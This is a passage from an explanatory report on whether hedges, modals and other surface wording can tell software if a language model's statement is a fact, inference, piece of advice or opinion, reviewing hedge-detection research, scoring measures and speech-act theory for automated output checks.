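# Can surface wording reliably reveal what kind of claim a model is making?

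## What kinds of claim does a model make, and what counts as surface wording?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies to requests. Its replies usually mix several kinds of statement. A chatbot's answer to a question about a fever may include a fact about a drug, a guess at the cause of the illness, an instruction on how to take the tablets and an opinion on which tablets are better. Each kind can be wrong in a different way, so a company that wants to check the reply before the user reads it needs to know which kind each statement is. The easiest method is to look for words that signal the kind, such as "probably" for a guess, "you should" for advice and "I think" for an opinion. Whether this can work depends on what the kinds are and what the wording could reveal about them.

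### Four claim types

Two questions separate the types. What would show the claim wrong? And what should the hearer do with it?

"Ibuprofen lowers fever" is a **factual** claim because publicly available evidence could show it to be wrong, such as a trial in which patients' temperatures stayed up. The hearer should believe it or look it up. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, use a similar definition, in which a fact is something that people can check against empirical evidence. "Factual" here describes the kind of claim, not whether it is true, so "Ibuprofen raises fever" is also a factual claim, though a false one. A claim can be factual even if it contains a vague word. In *Identifying Appropriate Support for Propositions in Online User Comments*, Park and Cardie (2014) classified statements that members of the public had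 made about proposed US regulations, and they count "food allergies are rare" as verifiable. Readers may disagree about where "rare" begins, but they all know that the claim is about the share of the population with food allergies.

"Your fever is probably viral, since it came with a cough" is an **inferential** claim. Its conclusion may be false, which a throat swab might show by turning up a bacterial infection. Or the conclusion may be true but the reasoning poor, because the user never mentioned a cough or because a cough is weaker evidence of a virus than the claim implies. The hearer should weigh the step from premise to conclusion, so the natural reply is "What makes you think so?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* makes a related distinction between asserting and conjecturing: "How do you know?" is a fair reply to an assertion but an odd one to a conjecture.

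"Take ibuprofen with food" is an **advisory** claim, which the hearer is meant to act on. It doesn't describe anything, so no observation could show it false, but it can still be bad advice if it is useless or harmful to this particular patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list but not in the cart, the man has made a mistake in his shopping. If butter is in the cart but not in the notes, the detective has made a mistake in his record. Advice is like the shopping list, while facts and inferences are like the notes.

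"Ibuprofen is the nicer drug" is an **opinion**, because two people can know everything about both drugs and still disagree without either being mistaken. The sorting instructions in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) define subjective statements similarly, as judgements or perspectives "that may vary between individuals". Everyday usage is looser. *Opinion Events*, by Lewandowska-Tomaszczyk, Liebeskind and colleagues, includes expert opinions in the category, though these rest on evidence and professional knowledge. A doctor's "opinion" that a fever is viral has premises that another doctor can examine, so by the tests used here it is an inference.

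Researchers draw the lines between these kinds of claim differently. Park and Cardie treat most statements about the future as unverifiable, because no direct evidence yet exists that the event will happen. They make an exception when someone's policy determines the outcome, as in "The store will be open this Sunday." They would therefore group "Your fever will be gone by Friday" with opinions. In this report it counts as an inference, because readers can inspect the grounds for it and check on Friday whether it was right.

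The four types also differ in more than one way. Facts and inferences differ in what supports them, advice differs from both in its purpose, and opinions differ from the others in whether evidence could settle them. A sentence can therefore belong to two types at once. "People with your symptoms usually take ibuprofen" is a statistical claim that a survey could refute, but it is also advice if the model writes it to someone with a fever who has just asked what to do.

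A statement about other people's habits can legally count as investment advice. Under MiFID II, the European Union's law on investment services, a firm generally needs authorisation to give such advice and must make sure that what it recommends suits the client. The *Supervisory briefing on understanding the definition of advice under MiFID II* (2023) from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, considers a firm that shows a client several products and highlights one with the phrase "people like you tend to buy this product". ESMA treats the phrase as an implicit way of presenting the product as suitable, so the firm has given investment advice if the law's other tests are met.

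### Phrasing, function and basis

A label such as "fact" or "advice" can describe a sentence's phrasing, function or basis. Its *phrasing* is the writer's choice of words and grammar. Its *function* is what it does in the conversation, such as inform, recommend or warn. Its *basis* is what the writer relies on, such as a measurement, a published source, reasoning or taste.

A surface cue is a word, phrase or grammatical form visible in the text. Examples include hedges such as "perhaps", which weaken the speaker's commitment; evidentials such as "reportedly", which indicate how the speaker came to know something; modals such as "should"; and the command form of a verb. The user's question, the earlier conversation and the documents the model looked up are not surface wording, even if a checking program has access to all of them.

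An utterance's phrasing often doesn't match its function. Bunt (2019), in *Guidelines for using ISO standard 24617-2*, points out that "Why don't you go ahead" has the form of a question but usually makes a suggestion. The standard is an international scheme for labelling what people do with their utterances in dialogue. Bunt advises labellers to "Think functionally, not formally", putting themselves in the addressee's place and asking what the speaker is trying to achieve.

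Sometimes only the earlier conversation shows whether a statement is information or advice. ESMA gives the example of an alert that a share has reached a certain price. The alert is information on its own, but it completes a recommendation if the firm had earlier recommended selling at that price. Similarly, in the fever example, a chatbot that has already told the user to take a tablet every six hours might later say, "It has been six hours since your last dose." In that conversation the sentence works as advice, although nothing in its wording marks it as such.

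Explicit labels in a text don't settle what kind of claim it makes either. According to ESMA, if a firm tells a client that its product would suit the client's needs, adding that this is not advice probably doesn't change the nature of the message. Softer wording may not change it either. The briefing's examples of services that can amount to investment advice include a website that works out an investor's risk profile and then presents a portfolio with the words "this might be appropriate for you".

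The basis of a claim is even harder to see from its wording. "Your fever is viral" reports a finding if a laboratory has just identified the virus, but the same sentence is an inference if the user has only mentioned a cough. Adding words to a claim doesn't always change the kind of evidence it needs. Park and Cardie give "Peanuts do not kill people" the same class with "Clearly" or "I believe" in front of it, because the same evidence bears on all three versions. Lewandowska-Tomaszczyk and colleagues observe that statements of fact don't normally carry qualifiers such as "seems" or "probably", but that a speaker can make an opinion resemble a fact by dropping the qualifier. "Ibuprofen is the nicer drug" has the same grammar as "Ibuprofen is the cheaper drug", but only the second can be checked against a price list.

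Reported speech can place an opinion inside a factual claim. Park and Cardie class "The governor said that he enjoyed it" as verifiable, since a recording could show what the governor said, whatever he felt. By the same reasoning, "Many patients say ibuprofen is the nicer drug" is a factual claim about what patients say. Grammar may also leave it unclear who is making a claim. Metropolitansky and Larson discuss a sentence in which John stresses how much executives had helped him, ending with "highlighting the importance of mentorship". John may have talked about mentorship, or the writer may have added that part as an interpretation, in which case no record of John's words could confirm it.

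*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), a study of how well language models check facts in several languages, used one prompt to assess whether each claim was checkable and another to assess whether the text framed it as fact or opinion. "I think ibuprofen lowers fever" would count as checkable under the first prompt and, quite possibly, as opinion under the second.

### What a gate does with the label

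A gate is an automatic check that releases, changes or blocks an output according to its label. Outputs need sorting before they reach a gate because no single check suits every type. Searching medical journals for proof that ibuprofen is "nicer" wastes effort, and confirming that ibuprofen lowers fever does not show that a particular user should take it.

Factual claims are checked against sources. In the common procedure that Metropolitansky and Larson describe, a program splits an answer into simple claims, retrieves evidence for each and judges each one separately. Their own system, Claimify, first sets aside sentences that contain nothing verifiable and removes the unverifiable parts of mixed sentences. Given "Take ibuprofen with food, because it can irritate the stomach", this step should keep only the claim that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach. If the program mistakes a factual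 claim for advice or opinion, that claim never gets fact-checked.

Checking an inference requires checking its premises, for example whether the user mentioned a cough and whether a cough supports the conclusion. Park and Cardie similarly match support to the type of statement. They ask for evidence for a verifiable public claim and a reason for an unverifiable one, and they make evidence optional when people describe their own experience, which may be private or impossible to document.

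Advice has to meet professional rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid customers to build or offer tools that give other people tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. A gate that enforces this rule must detect whether a reply is tailored. "Take ibuprofen with food" reads the same whether it comes from a general leaflet or from a long exchange about one patient's kidneys.

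The standard for opinions is usually a neutrality policy. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* lists avoiding "steering users with an agenda" among the company's written principles for model behaviour. A reply can steer users through its choice of facts without stating an opinion, so here too the gate has to check more than the wording.

New York has a different kind of rule, which covers conversations between children under 18 and companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner. The bill text from the New York State Senate lists outputs "framed as the covered AI companion's personal opinions" among the features it treats as unsafe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the legislation on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that a violation can lead to a lawsuit by the state's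 attorney general and even to the shutdown of the chatbot. Because this clause applies to how outputs are framed, "I think" and "my favourite" are direct evidence of a breach. Surface cues are most useful for a rule like this, since most gates depend on a claim's function or basis, which surface cues indicate only indirectly.

### How to score the guess

We can measure how good a clue the wording is. Suppose a program flags a sentence as advice whenever it contains "should" or a verb in the command form, and people have labelled the same 1,000 sentences by hand. The counts below are invented.

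| | Advice | Not advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that deserve the flag, here 80 of 170, or 47%. *Recall* is the share of items deserving a flag that get one, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of items not deserving a flag that get one, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse. This program wrongly flags only a tenth of the harmless sentences, but more than half of its flags are wrong.

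The reason is the *base rate*, the share of all items that belong to the target class, which is 10% in the table. If only 10 sentences in 1,000 were advice and the program kept its recall and false positive rate, it would flag 8 of them correctly and 99 others by mistake, and its precision would fall to about 7%. A score from a test set with a lot of advice can therefore be a poor guide to precision in a service where advice is rare.

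Accuracy can be high despite this kind of failure. The program in the table labels 890 of 1,000 sentences correctly, but a program that never labeled a sentence as advice would get 900 right. Researchers often report *macro-F1* for that reason. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it is low whenever either of them is low. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes with equal weight, however rare a class is. In the table, F1 is 0.59 for advice and 0.94 for the rest, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.76. The program that never labels a sentence as advice gets 0 for advice and 0.95 for the rest, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.47.

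All of these figures treat the human labels as correct, but people disagree about labels. *Annotator agreement* measures how far they agree beyond chance. If the rows of the table came from a second person instead of a program, the two people would agree on 89% of the sentences. But one would label 10% of sentences as advice and the other 17%, and two people labeling at random at those rates would agree 76.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here gives (0.89 − 0.764) ÷ (1 − 0.764), or 0.53. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance and can handle more than two annotators.

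Low agreement between annotators may come from careless labelling or from ambiguous sentences. Park and Cardie report that their annotators disagreed about statements such as "Airlines have to provide compensation for both fees and lost bags", which could be a description of the law or a demand for a new one. A program that picks one reading will be marked right or wrong depending on which annotator's label went into the test set.

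## Which words mark certainty and source, and how accurately can software read them?

English has many words and phrases that show how sure a speaker is of a claim or where the claim came from. Linguists study them as hedging, evidentiality and modality, which overlap. For example, "seems" in "It seems to be flu" both weakens the claim and shows that the speaker is going by appearances. To sort claims by such words, a program needs each word to have one regular meaning and writers to use it whenever that meaning applies, but neither condition holds reliably in English.

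### Hedges, evidentials and modals

George Lakoff, who introduced hedges to linguistics in the early 1970s, was interested in the edges of categories. A penguin is an atypical bird, so a speaker may call it "sort of a bird" while knowing exactly what a penguin is. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (Paige, Soubki and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea from Lakoff to a 1982 study of conversations between physicians by Ellen Prince and two colleagues. Prince's group separated hedges that make the content less precise from hedges that weaken the speaker's commitment to it. "He has sort of a rash" makes the content less precise. "I think he has a rash" keeps the content the same but expresses doubt, and "According to the nurse, he has a rash" shifts responsibility for the claim to the nurse.

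Of these three sentences, only the one with "I think" directly expresses doubt about whether the patient has a rash. Speakers can hedge even when describing something in plain view. Paige and colleagues quote an experiment in which partners repeatedly described the same pictures to each other. One picture was "a car, sort of silvery purple colored" in the first round and "the purple car" by the fifth. The partners dropped "sort of" because they had settled on a name for the car, not because they had learned more about it.

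Ken Hyland's 1998 book on research articles ties hedging more closely to certainty. He defined it as the expression of "tentativeness and possibility" (quoted in *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates*, Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2012). A well-known example is Watson and Crick's "wish to suggest" a structure for DNA, which sounds tentative, though scholars have argued over whether they really meant to be modest. Greg Myers went further and claimed that hedging is so common in research articles that an unhedged claim is probably not a statement of new knowledge. If he is right, a missing hedge in a journal article is a sign that the field already accepts the claim, but chatbot replies follow no such convention.

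Some languages, such as Turkish, mark the source of a claim in the grammar of the verb, using forms called evidentials, but English leaves it to optional words like "apparently" and "reportedly". Suppose someone writes, "The pharmacy has closed." The writer may have found the door locked, inferred it from seeing the lights off, or read it on a forum. "Reportedly" would indicate the forum, but without it the sentence fits all three cases. A search for "reportedly" could therefore have high precision for second-hand claims but very low recall.

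*A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words* (Chen, Song and Heo, 2017) cites a finding by Horn (2001) that scientists often omit the hedge when they paraphrase a hedged claim from the literature. Readers of the paraphrase then can't tell that the original was tentative.

Modals such as "may", "must" and "should" can each concern either what is true (*epistemic* use) or what somebody is allowed or obliged to do (*deontic* use). The distinction matters here because epistemic modals tend to appear in facts and inferences, while deontic ones often appear in advice.

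### One word, several jobs

The same modal can do either job:

| Word | About what is true | About what to do |
|---|---|---|
| should | The tablets should work within an hour. (expectation) | You should take the tablets with food. (advice) |
| must | You must be dehydrated. (deduction) | You must drink more water. (duty) |
| may | The rash may spread. (possibility) | You may take a second tablet at noon. (permission) |

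In these pairs, the rest of the sentence shows which reading is right. "Be dehydrated" describes a state nobody would order a patient to be in, while "drink more water" is something a patient can do. But some sentences allow both readings. "The nurse must be here by eight" could be a hospital rule or a guess based on when the nurse's bus arrives. "Patients may leave after lunch" could grant permission or warn staff that the ward might empty. The wording alone can't settle these cases, but one more sentence of context usually would.

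"I think" has at least three uses. It marks doubt in "I think the pharmacy closes at six" and introduces an opinion in "I think ibuprofen is the nicer drug". In "I think you've misread the label", it may just be politeness from a pharmacist who is sure. Paige and colleagues point out that "I think it's a little odd" is often a hedge but may not be one in reply to "So what do *you* think?" In speech, stress can show which use is meant. Someone who says "*I* think he'll win" is stating a view, while someone who says "I *think* he'll win" is less sure. Written replies rarely show stress, so software usually can't use it to tell these meanings apart.

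Still, people's hedges carry information. In a 1993 experiment by Smith and Clark, described by Paige and colleagues, people tried to recall the answers to trivia questions. Those who felt less likely to know an answer expressed more doubt, and a later multiple-choice test confirmed that the feeling was accurate. The experiment doesn't show whether a language model's hedges match its confidence in the same way.

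### Does "must" weaken a claim?

Linguists disagree about what "must" does to a claim, even when it doesn't express duty. In 1972 Lauri Karttunen argued that "John must have left" expresses a weaker commitment than "John has left", since it implies that John's departure is not yet an established fact. Lassiter, in *The weakness of must*, defends this tradition and describes a later formal version, in which "must" means that the claim holds in the most normal situations compatible with what the speaker knows. "It must be raining" would then leave open some abnormal possibility, such as a neighbour hosing down the windows.

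von Fintel and Gillies (2010), in *Must . . . Stay . . . Strong!*, reject the tradition, which they call a mantra. They agree that "It must be raining" is stronger than "It is almost certainly raining", which in turn is stronger than "It might be raining". But they deny that it is weaker than plain "It is raining". In their view, "must" shows that the speaker reached the claim indirectly, by inference, and this is independent of how strong the claim is. Someone watching the rain says "It's raining", while someone who sees wet umbrellas in the hall says "It must be raining". That would make "must" similar to the evidential markers of other languages. von Fintel and Gillies also offer an explanation of why listeners often hear a lack of confidence in it.

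Mandelkern, a philosopher of language, observes that people who accept "It must be raining out" are then ready to accept "It is raining out", so the two sentences seem equally strong. Goodhue, in *Must φ is felicitous only if φ is not known*, argues that "must" is appropriate only when the claim is not known, whatever the kind of evidence, and that this favours a weak meaning. In *Still going strong* (2021), von Fintel and Gillies answered newer defences of the weak view and again concluded that "must" is strong.

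A gate can treat the epistemic "must" as a fairly good sign of an inference, once a program has separated it from the "must" of duty. On either account of the word, a speaker who is looking straight at the rain has no reason to say "must". The word is much less useful as a sign of certainty, because listing it as a hedge or as a strengthener means taking a side in an unsettled dispute.

### A cue lexicon, step by step

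A cue lexicon is a list of words with rules for counting them. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, published theirs in full. They asked four language models to judge 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, and they wanted to measure how confident the models' explanations sounded. The procedure goes like this:

1. The program removes the verdict from the front of the explanation, converts the text to lower case and counts the words. It skips texts of fewer than 20 words.
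2. It looks for hedges, such as "perhaps", "probably", "might" and "may", and for strengtheners, such as "clearly", "definitely" and "certainly".
3. It matches whole words only. The "may" inside "maybe" doesn't count as a second hedge.
4. For a few entries it accepts any ending. The entry "seem*" covers "seems", "seemed" and "seemingly".
5. It ignores a match if "not", "no", "n't", "never", "neither" or "nor" occurs among the three words before it, so "not clearly" no longer counts as a strengthener.
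6. It subtracts the number of hedges from the number of strengtheners, divides by the number of words and multiplies by 100.

Choosing which words to leave out mattered as much as the rules. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva dropped "should" and "would" because these words mostly express obligation or a hypothetical case. They also considered counting "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, but none of the 200 randomly chosen occurrences they read was a hedge. About two-thirds were plain assertions, such as "Your reaction is reasonable", and the rest were phrases like "It's reasonable to feel upset". Even at the lowest rate reported, 0.16 per 100 words, counting one of these words as a hedge would have added about 24,000 false hedges across the models' 15 million words of explanations.

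Here are the matching rules applied to four invented sentences, ignoring the minimum length:

| Sentence | Words matched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe the cough seems worse at night. | maybe, seems | Two hedges: right |
| You should take the tablets with food. | none | No marker: right |
| You may take a second tablet at noon. | may | One hedge: wrong |
| The doctor never said it was definitely flu. | definitely | One strengthener: wrong |

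The third sentence gives permission and expresses no doubt, but the lexicon has only one entry for "may". The fourth fails because "never" is four words before "definitely" and the window is three words long. A window of four would fix this sentence but would wrongly cancel the strengthener in "Never mind, it is definitely flu". The second sentence comes out right only because the lexicon omits "should". For the same reason, "The tablets should work within an hour" gets no marker, although the writer is only stating an expectation.

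van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that the lexicon treats ambiguous words uniformly and only partly captures longer expressions such as "I'm not entirely sure, but...". They also warn that their exclusions may not suit other subjects. These are tolerable faults in their study, which compares average scores between versions of the same dilemma. If the program misreads "may" equally often in both versions, the error largely cancels out. A gate has no such protection, since it has to decide about one sentence at a time. The 20-word minimum points to the same problem. The sentence about the cough has seven words and two hedges, so its score would be −28.6, but without "maybe" it would be −16.7.

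### The 2010 competition

The largest early test of hedge detection was a competition at CoNLL, a yearly conference on computational language learning. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes the task and the entries of 23 teams. Linguists marked every cue of uncertainty in a collection of biomedical articles and in paragraphs from Wikipedia. A sentence counted as uncertain if it had at least one cue, and as factual otherwise. The teams' programs had to reproduce those labels on new text.

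The annotators marked a word only where it worked as a cue in context, so a team could not win just by searching for "may". Any sentence without a cue of uncertainty counted as "factual", which would include an instruction such as "Take ibuprofen with food" and an opinion such as "Ibuprofen is the nicer drug". A high score in the competition therefore shows that a program can find the cues that linguists mark, but not that the remaining sentences are factual claims in the sense used here, which nobody checked.

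The competition's list of cues also conflicts with the lexicon in the moral judgment study. Farkas and colleagues include "should" and "would" among their typical hedges, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva exclude both. The 2026 lexicon lists "clearly" and "obviously" as strengtheners, while the 2010 list includes them among the typical suspects for Wikipedia, since a writer can use them to cover for a missing source. Each choice suits its purpose, but a gate's designer would get opposite readings of "Ibuprofen is clearly safe" depending on which list they borrowed.

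The results differed sharply between the two kinds of text. The scores below are percentages, and they refer to the uncertain class.

| | Biomedical articles | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Test sentences | 5,003 | 9,634 |
| Uncertain sentences | 790 | 2,234 |
| Best F1 | 86.4 | 60.2 |
| Precision of that system | 85.0 | 72.0 |
| Recall of that system | 87.7 | 51.7 |

On Wikipedia, the best system missed about 1,080 of the 2,234 uncertain sentences. A gate built on the competition's rule would have treated those missed sentences as factual.

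Wikipedia was harder partly because uncertainty had a broader meaning there. Its editors warn against "weasel words", which make a vague statement sound important. "Some people claim that this results in a better taste" is an example, because the reader can't tell who the people are. Superlatives, generalisations such as "widely" and phrases such as "It is known" can also count. Choi and colleagues later worked with the same data and extracted 220 different cue words from the biomedical text and 3,740 from Wikipedia. Some of the annotated Wikipedia cues, such as "certain leisure or cultural activities", were so specific that a program is unlikely to encounter them again.

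In a second task, programs had to find which part of a sentence each cue affects. Farkas and colleagues give the example "Mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis." The thickening is an observation, and only the cystitis, an inflammation of the bladder, is in doubt. A gate needs this information because labeling the whole sentence "uncertain" would mix a finding with a guess. The example also shows why single words are not enough, since neither "raises" nor "question" is speculative by itself. The best system scored 57.3 on biomedical text under strict scoring, which gave credit only when a program found the exact cue phrase and both ends of the affected passage.

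### Later systems

Software's accuracy on biomedical text improved little between 2010 and 2018. *Jointly Learning to Label Sentences and Tokens* (Rei and Søgaard, 2018) describes a neural network trained to label whole sentences and cue words at the same time. The network reached an F1 of 87.2, less than one point above the winner of the 2010 competition.

Wikipedia left more room for improvement. Katerenchuk and Levitan (2024), in *You Should Probably Read This*, reached 70.2, about ten points more than the 2010 winner. That figure is slightly high because they chose the best model after trying all of their models on the test sentences. The best of the three they had selected beforehand scored 69.7. They also trained a network on only the part of speech of each word (noun, verb, adverb and so on), without the words themselves, and it still scored 55.7. Much of what the detectors pick up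 on Wikipedia may therefore be sentence structure, which is even further from a sentence's meaning than a cue word is.

Spontaneous speech has its own kinds of hedge. Paige and colleagues studied transcripts of 63 retellings of Road Runner cartoons, in which speakers hedged with "like", "just", "or something" and even word endings, as in "circley". They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find these hedges using four-fifths of the labelled transcripts and tested it on the rest, repeating the process so that each transcript was used for testing once. BERT reached an F1 of 90.8. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 71.2 when given an instruction and three examples, and at most 53.6 without the examples.

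The comparison between BERT and GPT-4o partly measures familiarity with the researchers' labelling rules. They did not count "uh" and similar hesitations as hedges, because speakers may not produce them on purpose. BERT had learned this rule from thousands of labelled lines. In a sample of 100 errors, GPT-4o had wrongly flagged 66 items, 37 of which were such hesitations. GPT-4o is now an old model, so its score is a poor guide to what current systems can do, but a current model would also have to learn which words its user wants to count.

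The researchers attributed 34 of 100 sampled BERT errors to mistakes in the human labels. Several of these involved "just" and "like". In "He just hits the ground", "just" may mean that he does nothing else, or it may soften the statement, and it's unclear from the transcript alone which is meant. Correcting the labels raised BERT's F1 to 92.5.

The most direct test comparing rules with language models comes from scientific writing. In *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty*, Ningrum, Mayr and colleagues (2025) built UnScientify, which compares each sentence with up to 89 patterns that combine words with grammar. It then looks for wording that cancels the uncertainty, as in "no evidence to support this hypothesis". Finally, it uses citations and phrases such as "our study" to work out whether the doubt belongs to the authors or to earlier research. That last step matters for a gate because a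 sentence like "Smith suspected a virus" reports someone else's doubt, which the writer may not share.

UnScientify correctly labelled 80.8% of 975 sentences from 312 articles. RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT trained on the same material, labelled 79.9% correctly, or about nine sentences fewer. GPT-4 reached at most 73.8% without training examples, and its answers in that setup varied on 98 sentences across three runs. As with GPT-4o, the GPT-4 figures describe a model that newer ones have long overtaken.

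UnScientify found 95.6% of the uncertain sentences in its test set, but its recall would be lower in ordinary text. Ningrum and colleagues collected 880 of the set's 975 sentences by searching for known cue words, so uncertainty expressed without a familiar cue had little chance of being included. One sentence that the system missed called for repeating the study elsewhere and with more participants, to make sure that its findings hold generally. Scientists would recognise this as an admission of uncertainty, although it contains no "may" or "perhaps".

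By the same numbers, a word search alone is imprecise. The annotators marked only 434 of the 975 sentences as expressing uncertainty. Even if the word search returned all 434, the other 446 of its 880 sentences did not express uncertainty. A gate that flagged every sentence containing a word from those lists would therefore have had a precision of at most 49%.

### Why accuracy changes with genre

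Choi and colleagues tested how well an uncertainty detector works on a different kind of text from the one it was trained on. They rebuilt the method that had won the Wikipedia part of the 2010 competition and trained it on the biomedical part. It scored an F1 of 87.8 on biomedical text, but only 60 on 153 sentences about genetically modified crops, with 65 on those from scientific abstracts and 57 on those from US newspapers. Only about 37 of the 153 sentences were uncertain, so chance could move these figures by several points, but it could hardly explain a drop of more than 25.

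Adding more training text from a different genre made the detector worse. When Choi and colleagues trained it on the biomedical articles and Wikipedia together, it found 93% of the uncertain sentences, but only 21% of the sentences it flagged were actually uncertain. The combined list of cues had become so long that almost any sentence might contain one. Long sentences were especially likely to be wrongly flagged. With their best model, wrongly flagged sentences averaged 35 words, compared with 22 for missed ones.

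Such drops occur partly because a word's usual function depends on the genre. In a journal, "suggest" usually hedges a conclusion, as in "These results suggest a viral cause", while in a chat it may give advice, as in "I suggest you rest". A detector trained on journals has had few examples of "suggest" used to give advice, so it will tend to label the chat sentence as a hedge.

Longer phrases are more dependable cues, but they tend to belong to one style of writing. Chen and colleagues report a classification in which "hypothesized that" and "raising the possibility that" are strong signs of speculation, while "suppose" and "would" are weak ones that often lead to false alarms. The strong phrases are typical of scientific prose and rare in conversation, so a designer who wants cues that occur often in conversation has to accept more false alarms.

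People also agree less about what counts as a hedge in unfamiliar kinds of text. The two annotators in the study of modified crops followed the competition's rules and reached a kappa of 0.67. They disagreed, for instance, about a sentence saying that cassava production had increased "more than threefold", because one of them took "more than" as a sign of uncertainty. Choi and colleagues tested their detector only on sentences where both annotators agreed, so its score on all the sentences might well have been lower.

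The obvious remedy is to label new examples for each genre. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that an accurate cue detector needs 3,000 to 5,000 hand-labelled sentences for every new subject or style. A company whose chatbot does one thing can manage this. It is harder for a general assistant, which may explain a drug trial in the style of a journal, comfort the user in the style of a friend and then write dosing instructions in one reply.

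### A hedge does not identify a claim type

Suppose a program found every hedge without error. It would still not know what kind of claim it had found, because all four types can carry the same hedge:

- "Ibuprofen may irritate the stomach" is a factual claim that trials can test.
- "Your fever may be viral" is an inference from the user's symptoms.
- "You may want to take it with food" is advice.
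- "Ibuprofen may be the nicer drug" is an opinion, stated cautiously.

A lexicon finds one hedge in each sentence. Without the hedges, the sentences become "Ibuprofen irritates the stomach", "Your fever is viral", "Take it with food" and "Ibuprofen is the nicer drug". They still belong to four different types, but the competition's rule would now label all of them factual. Adding or removing a hedge changes how strongly the writer commits to a claim, but it usually doesn't change what could show the claim wrong or what the reader should do with it.

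Software can also mistake a cautiously worded claim for no claim at all. In one part of their study, van Nuenen and Sachdeva let the models answer moral dilemmas freely and used GPT-4.1-mini to sort the answers by whom they blamed. It put 40% of a small validation sample in the category for answers without a verdict, compared with 15% to 19% for human readers. They suggest it probably misclassified hedged or advice-like answers as refusals to judge. A gate that made the same error would let gently worded opinions pass unchecked.

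Mixed sentences make the problem worse. Katerenchuk and Levitan open with a doctor who tells a patient, "I think you need surgery immediately!" They present "I think" as a sign of uncertainty about the diagnosis, which many patients would overlook. A perfect hedge detector would label the sentence uncertain, but the gate would still have to identify both the doctor's inference about the illness and the recommendation to have surgery urgently.

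## How accurately can software tell what a sentence is doing, such as asserting or advising?

Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have built programs that sort sentences by what the writer is doing, such as informing, advising or promising. These programs are good at recognising questions, less good at telling advice from information, and poor at telling an explanation from a plain statement.

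### Speech acts

The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people do things by speaking, such as betting, warning or promising. *Imperative Interference* (2026), a study of how language models respond to commands in different languages, restates his distinction between what a speaker says, what the speaker does by saying it, and what results. Suppose a guest says, "It's cold in here." The guest has commented on the temperature and probably also asked the host to close the window. As a result, the host may close it or take offence. Philosophers call the asking the *illocutionary force* of the utterance.

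The American philosopher John Searle separated force from content. "You will close the window" and "Close the window" have the same content, but one predicts and the other orders. Searle also sorted speech acts into five classes. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which used the classes to code what language models said to each other in the game *Among Us*, defines them roughly like this:

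- *Assertives* present something as true: "The pharmacy closes at six."
- *Directives* try to get the hearer to act: "Take the tablets with food."
- *Commissives* commit the speaker to a future action: "I'll ring you tomorrow."
- *Expressives* report a state of mind: "I'm sorry you're ill."
- *Declarations* change an institutional state: "You're discharged", from a doctor with the power to discharge patients.

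In an *indirect* speech act, the grammar suggests one act and the speaker performs another. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) gives three ways to get music turned down: "Turn the music down", "Could you turn the music down?" and "The music is too loud". All three are directives, but they are phrased as a command, a question and a statement. Politeness explains much of this. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson argued in 1987 that directives intrude on the hearer, so speakers soften them. *DRInQ* (2026), a test of how well models understand implied meaning, notes that speakers can also use questions to insult, warn or invite.

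Software can recognize some indirect speech acts much more easily than others. "Could you" is such a common way to make a request that a program can learn it as a pattern, much like "please". "The music is too loud" can also be a request, but no word in it marks it as one, and in a restaurant review the same sentence is just a complaint.

### Where the four claim types fall

Three of the four claim types used here belong to the same one of Searle's classes:

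| Claim type | Example | Searle's class |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Ibuprofen lowers fever. | Assertive |
| Inferential | Your fever is probably viral. | Assertive |
| Opinion | Ibuprofen is the nicer drug. | Assertive |
| Advisory | Take ibuprofen with food. | Directive |

Even a perfect five-way tagger would therefore only separate advice from the rest. For example, if an answer contained five facts, two inferences, one opinion and two pieces of advice, the tagger would correctly label eight sentences as assertive. If the gate then sent all eight to a fact-checker, it would send the two inferences and the opinion by mistake, even though the tagger had made no errors.

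The directive class is also wider than advice. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025), a paper on choosing the best of several candidate replies, puts "You should try the new Italian restaurant downtown" in the same class as "Fill out this form before the appointment". The class also includes replies to offers, such as "Yes, I'd love to join you for dinner!" A gate that looks for medical or financial advice would have to separate it from other directives, such as a chatbot's request that the user upload a file.

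Some sentences belong in two classes at once. *PRISMA* (2026), a proposal for organising drug information, assigns Searle's classes of speech act to different kinds of drug statement. It treats side effects as assertive, but dosing and drug interactions as both assertive and directive. Warnings against using a drug in certain patients count as directive because they instruct the professional to avoid it. "Ibuprofen is unsuitable in late pregnancy" would therefore count as directive, even though it is worded as a statement of fact. A tagger that allows only one label per sentence would have to omit either the assertive or the directive label from a dosing statement.

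### Two decades of tagging telephone calls

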